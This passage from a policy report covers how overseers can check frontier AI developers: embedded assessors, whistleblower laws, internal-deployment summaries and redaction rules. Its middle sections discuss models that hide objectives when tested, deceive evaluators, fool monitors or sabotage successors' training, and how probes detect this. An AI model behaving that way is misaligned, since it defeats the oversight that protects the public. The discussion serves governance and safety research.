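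Charnock and colleagues recommend terms that would make it easier to notice if a developer pulls back. Assessors would see whatever employees doing similar work can see, and the developer would have to explain any refusal. The assessors would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could ask them to redact sensitive information, but not merely because a finding was unfavourable, and the assessors would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Reports of serious problems would go to the company's board, and to the government if other channels failed.

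Continuous access also makes it harder for a company to behave well only while someone is watching, as happened when air monitors ran on a known schedule. But assessors who work beside the same people for years may come to see problems the way those people do. Rotating assessors would reduce that risk, though each new team would need time to learn the developer's systems.

### Employees who know what is missing

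An outsider who finds no record of a failed test can't tell whether the test never happened or the developer hid the result, but an employee who ran the test can. California's law protects certain employees who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or suitable colleagues. The employees must reasonably believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the reporting law.

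If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who reported every month, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any the report accuses.

The protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the Assembly's analysis, lawmakers removed contractors from it. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees. In the earlier example, 100 people knew about a hazard and each had a 1% chance of telling the overseer, so the chance that at least one would do so was 63%. If only 20 of them had protection and the rest stayed silent, the chance would fall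 to 18%.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the internal reporting duties in Illinois go further than those in the other two states.

An employee can be mistaken or know only part of what happened, so a regulator would need to obtain the records to check a report. Employee reports therefore work well alongside embedded assessors, because an assessor with the right access could quickly look for a test that an employee said was missing.

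### What behavioural tests can't establish

Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026) that testing a model's behaviour can't support some of the most important safety claims. A model that hides an objective whenever it recognises a test produces the same results as a model with no such objective.

The argument is strongest for a model that never slips. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and such a model passes each test with probability $b$. After $n$ independent tests without a failure, the probability of a hidden objective is

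$$\frac{0.05\,b^n}{0.05\,b^n + 0.95}.$$

If $b$ is 90%, 20 clean tests reduce the probability from 5% to about 0.6%. If $b$ is 100%, it stays at 5% however many tests the evaluator runs. So behavioural tests provide evidence about models that hide imperfectly. But an evaluator can't learn from the tests alone how well a model hides.

Seth and Sankarapu also compare what 21 governance instruments appear to require with what outside evaluators can usually see. They give SB 53 their worst rating because they think its claims about catastrophic risk presume access that evaluators don't have. The law requires less than this rating suggests, since developers must describe their methods and results and avoid misleading statements, but they don't have to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could satisfy the law while outsiders remained unable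 to verify its claims. The public might then mistake compliance for proof of safety.

#### Would deeper access help?

Seth and Sankarapu propose giving evaluators access to a model's internal workings. One method uses a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In another study, teams competed to discover a model's hidden objective, and those with tools for examining its internals did better than a team without access to the relevant data.

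These results suggest that deeper access reveals things that outside tests miss, but it may not be enough to verify that a model is never deceptive. A probe with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about ten of every 1,000 answers from an honest model. It would flag nearly 60 if the model deceived people in 5% of its answers, which is easy to notice, but only about 11 if the model did so once in 1,000 answers. A probe may also miss kinds of deception that its training examples didn't include. Seth and Sankarapu accept that current methods for studying a model's internals aren't mature enough to close the gap.

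Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, is more pessimistic. He distinguishes systems that are hard to oversee because of trade secrecy, such as a statistical tool used in criminal sentencing, from AI models that change their behaviour when they detect a test. Disclosure can fix the secrecy, but he argues that even full access to weights and training logs doesn't solve the second problem. His evidence is his own rating of six governance arrangements, and he says the ratings can't separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions. The experiments with probes and hidden objectives count against the strongest version of his claim, since evaluators with more access found more.

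Checking whether a developer's report matches what the developer knows is often easier than proving that a model has no hidden objective. Much of what the developer knows is in test logs, messages and employees' memories, so an overseer with access to these can find a concealed result even if nobody can yet interpret the model's internals.

### Models used only inside the company

California and New York define deployment as making a model available to a third party. A company can therefore use a new model for its own research for months without publishing a safety report on it. The state receives only the quarterly summaries, which are confidential.

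A developer has some control over when it submits those summaries and how much they contain. California lets it choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, while New York requires the state to agree to the change. Both laws require a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must explain in its framework how it assesses this risk, but if it carries out fewer assessments, it will have less to report.

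Neither law specifies what the summary should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests covering a model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. For example, a developer could report how long its models work without human guidance, what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors. These details matter because a faulty or compromised model could plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of its successors.

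The EU code calls for developers to describe how they have used a model and expect to use it, including in developing and evaluating other models. It leaves them a lot of freedom over how much detail to give.

An overseer can check a company's internal use of a model far less easily than a public release. The overseer can't buy access to the model and repeat the tests, and there are no customers to notice a problem. Embedded assessors and employees therefore matter more, because they can see which models the company is using.

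### The cost to security and trade secrets

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Someone who can examine a model's weights might steal them, and a detailed account of a company's safeguards could help an attacker get around them. Competitors could also learn a company's plans from how it divides its computing power. Charnock and colleagues add that rivals might speed up if they learned of a large shift towards internal research.

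Most of the replies depend on sharing less with the public than with the overseer. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed sharing commercially sensitive details only with government, and sharing information about risks and safeguards with other developers and independent experts. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any. A company could also publish some details after a delay, or report a trend in its computing use without giving the actual amounts.

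On-site work can be safer than sending sensitive files to an outside evaluator, but assessors may see secrets unrelated to their task. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting assessors, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site and requiring a waiting period before they join a competitor. Financial auditors and security testers already accept similar restrictions. But few people have the skills for this work, and long waiting periods would probably discourage some of them.

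Some of these protections also make it easier to hide a hazard. Developer staff who supervise the assessors can prevent leaks, but they can also steer the assessors away from embarrassing records. An overseer could reduce this problem by letting assessors choose which records to examine and having the developer supervise only how the assessors handle those records.

Confidential reports also make it harder for the public to check the overseer. California and New York exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. Both will publish anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. This may show that reports are arriving, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether anyone has acted on them, which was the problem with the EPA's backlog.

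A developer could also hide a bad result from its published report by calling it a trade secret. California and New York allow only redactions needed to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years. An investigator who obtained that text could check whether the redacted passage was really a trade secret.
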